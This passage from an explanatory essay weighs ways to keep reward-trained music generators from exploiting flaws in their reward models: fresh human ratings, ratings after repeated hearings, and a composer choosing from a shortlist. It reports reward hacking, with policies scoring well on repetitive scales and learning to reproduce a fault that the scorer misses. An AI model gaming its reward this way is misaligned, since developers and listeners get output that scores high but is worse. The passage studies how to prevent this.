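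The comparison is somewhat harsh on the ranking method, because a formula can pick the best of those 60 pieces instantly, while a person would have to listen to them all. The ranking method did win for two of the 16 raters, whose tastes were far from what the language model normally writes. Feedback should help most in such cases, since a rater with ordinary taste will probably find something to like in any varied batch.

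The inferred descriptions contributed very little. Removing them for five rounds changed the pieces' scores by an average of 0.13 points out of 100. In one run, the system perfectly satisfied a rater who liked rising melodies, though its descriptions never mentioned them. The system's average accuracy at predicting which of two unfamiliar pieces a rater would prefer ranged from 46% to 62%, depending on the rater and how much information it had.

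Some of the winning pieces were just repetitive scales. Hidaka and colleagues expect that human raters would reject these, which is plausible and would give human ratings one advantage over formulas. But raters get tired, and 20 rounds of four pieces is a lot of listening.

### Fresh ratings

The remaining remedies change what developers ask of people. The simplest is to collect new ratings on the current policy's output during training. If a fault initially appears in one of every 10,000 clips, a batch of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing it, so the original ratings may include no example. If the policy then learns to exploit the fault and it appears in 5% of clips, a new batch of 100 has a 99% chance of containing at least one example, which listeners can mark down.

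Fresh ratings can also show when to stop training. More training on a reward helps only while the policy's higher-scoring pieces tend to be better, and a developer can check this by correlating new ratings of those pieces with their predicted scores. With about 400 rated clips, a correlation of 0.1 is twice its standard error. Listening to that many 20-second clips takes a little over two hours.

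GenJam's mentors and Gwern both rated fresh output in every round, but neither project compared fresh ratings with the same number of old ones. The clearest evidence that fresh ratings matter still comes from Christiano and colleagues' experiment with Pong, not from music.

New ratings correct the reward model's errors in predicting how listeners will rate music, but not the listeners' own biases, such as a preference for the louder clip. Each round of ratings makes the reward model predict those biased preferences with more confidence.

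### The tenth hearing

To find out whether people still like a piece of music after repeated listening, developers can ask them to rate it after several hearings. Ten hearings of a three-minute piece take half an hour, so collecting one rating for each of 500 pieces would take 250 hours of listening. Five hundred ratings are too few to train a large reward model from scratch.

A design that needs fewer resources would keep the existing reward model for first impressions and train a small second model to predict how much a rating changes by the tenth hearing. The policy's reward would be the sum of the two predictions. If catchy but thin tunes typically lose two points and denser ones gain one, even a rough second model could change which pieces score highest.

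The experiments on repeated hearing give a reason to ask the question, but they don't show that a policy trained on the answers would write better music. A high rating on the tenth hearing may also partly reflect habit, as the ratings of the patchworks of unrelated pieces seemed to.

Delayed ratings can also be out of date. If people live with a piece for a month before rating it, the model may have been updated many times since it generated the piece. A developer could pause training while waiting for the ratings, or use them only to choose between finished models.

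### Leaving the choice to a composer

The last option is to let a composer, not the reward model, make the final decision. The system generates many pieces, the reward model narrows them down to a few, and the composer picks one, edits one or rejects them all.

Even a weak reward model is useful here. In the earlier example, reward and quality follow bell curves and correlate at 0.3. We can assume, generously, that the composer judges quality perfectly.

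| How the piece is chosen | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Reward model picks 1 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Composer picks 1 of 5 random pieces | 1.16 |
| Reward model picks 5 of 100, then the composer picks 1 | about 1.7 |

A composer with a good ear choosing from five options gets better results than a weak scorer choosing from a hundred, and using both works better than using either alone. The composer would also notice a buzz or a stuck note that the scorer had missed.

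Variety is more valuable when a composer makes the final choice from a reward model's shortlist. If the qualities of five finalists correlate at 0.9, choosing the best one improves the expected quality only about a third as much as choosing the best of five independent pieces. A reward model that always selects the same kind of piece gives the composer little to choose between, so this remedy works well with those that protect variety.

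Tokui and Iba's CONGA already worked this way, whereas Biles removed fitness evaluation from GenJam. Neither system was a controlled test of whether letting a composer make the final choice produces better music than relying on a score.

A composer's choices also reflect their own tastes. If those choices go back into training, they serve as one person's ratings, and the policy can exploit that person's blind spots. Keeping the choices out of training avoids this, but the composer then has to keep listening. That is reasonable for someone writing a film score, but not for a service that generates a new track whenever one of its millions of users presses play.
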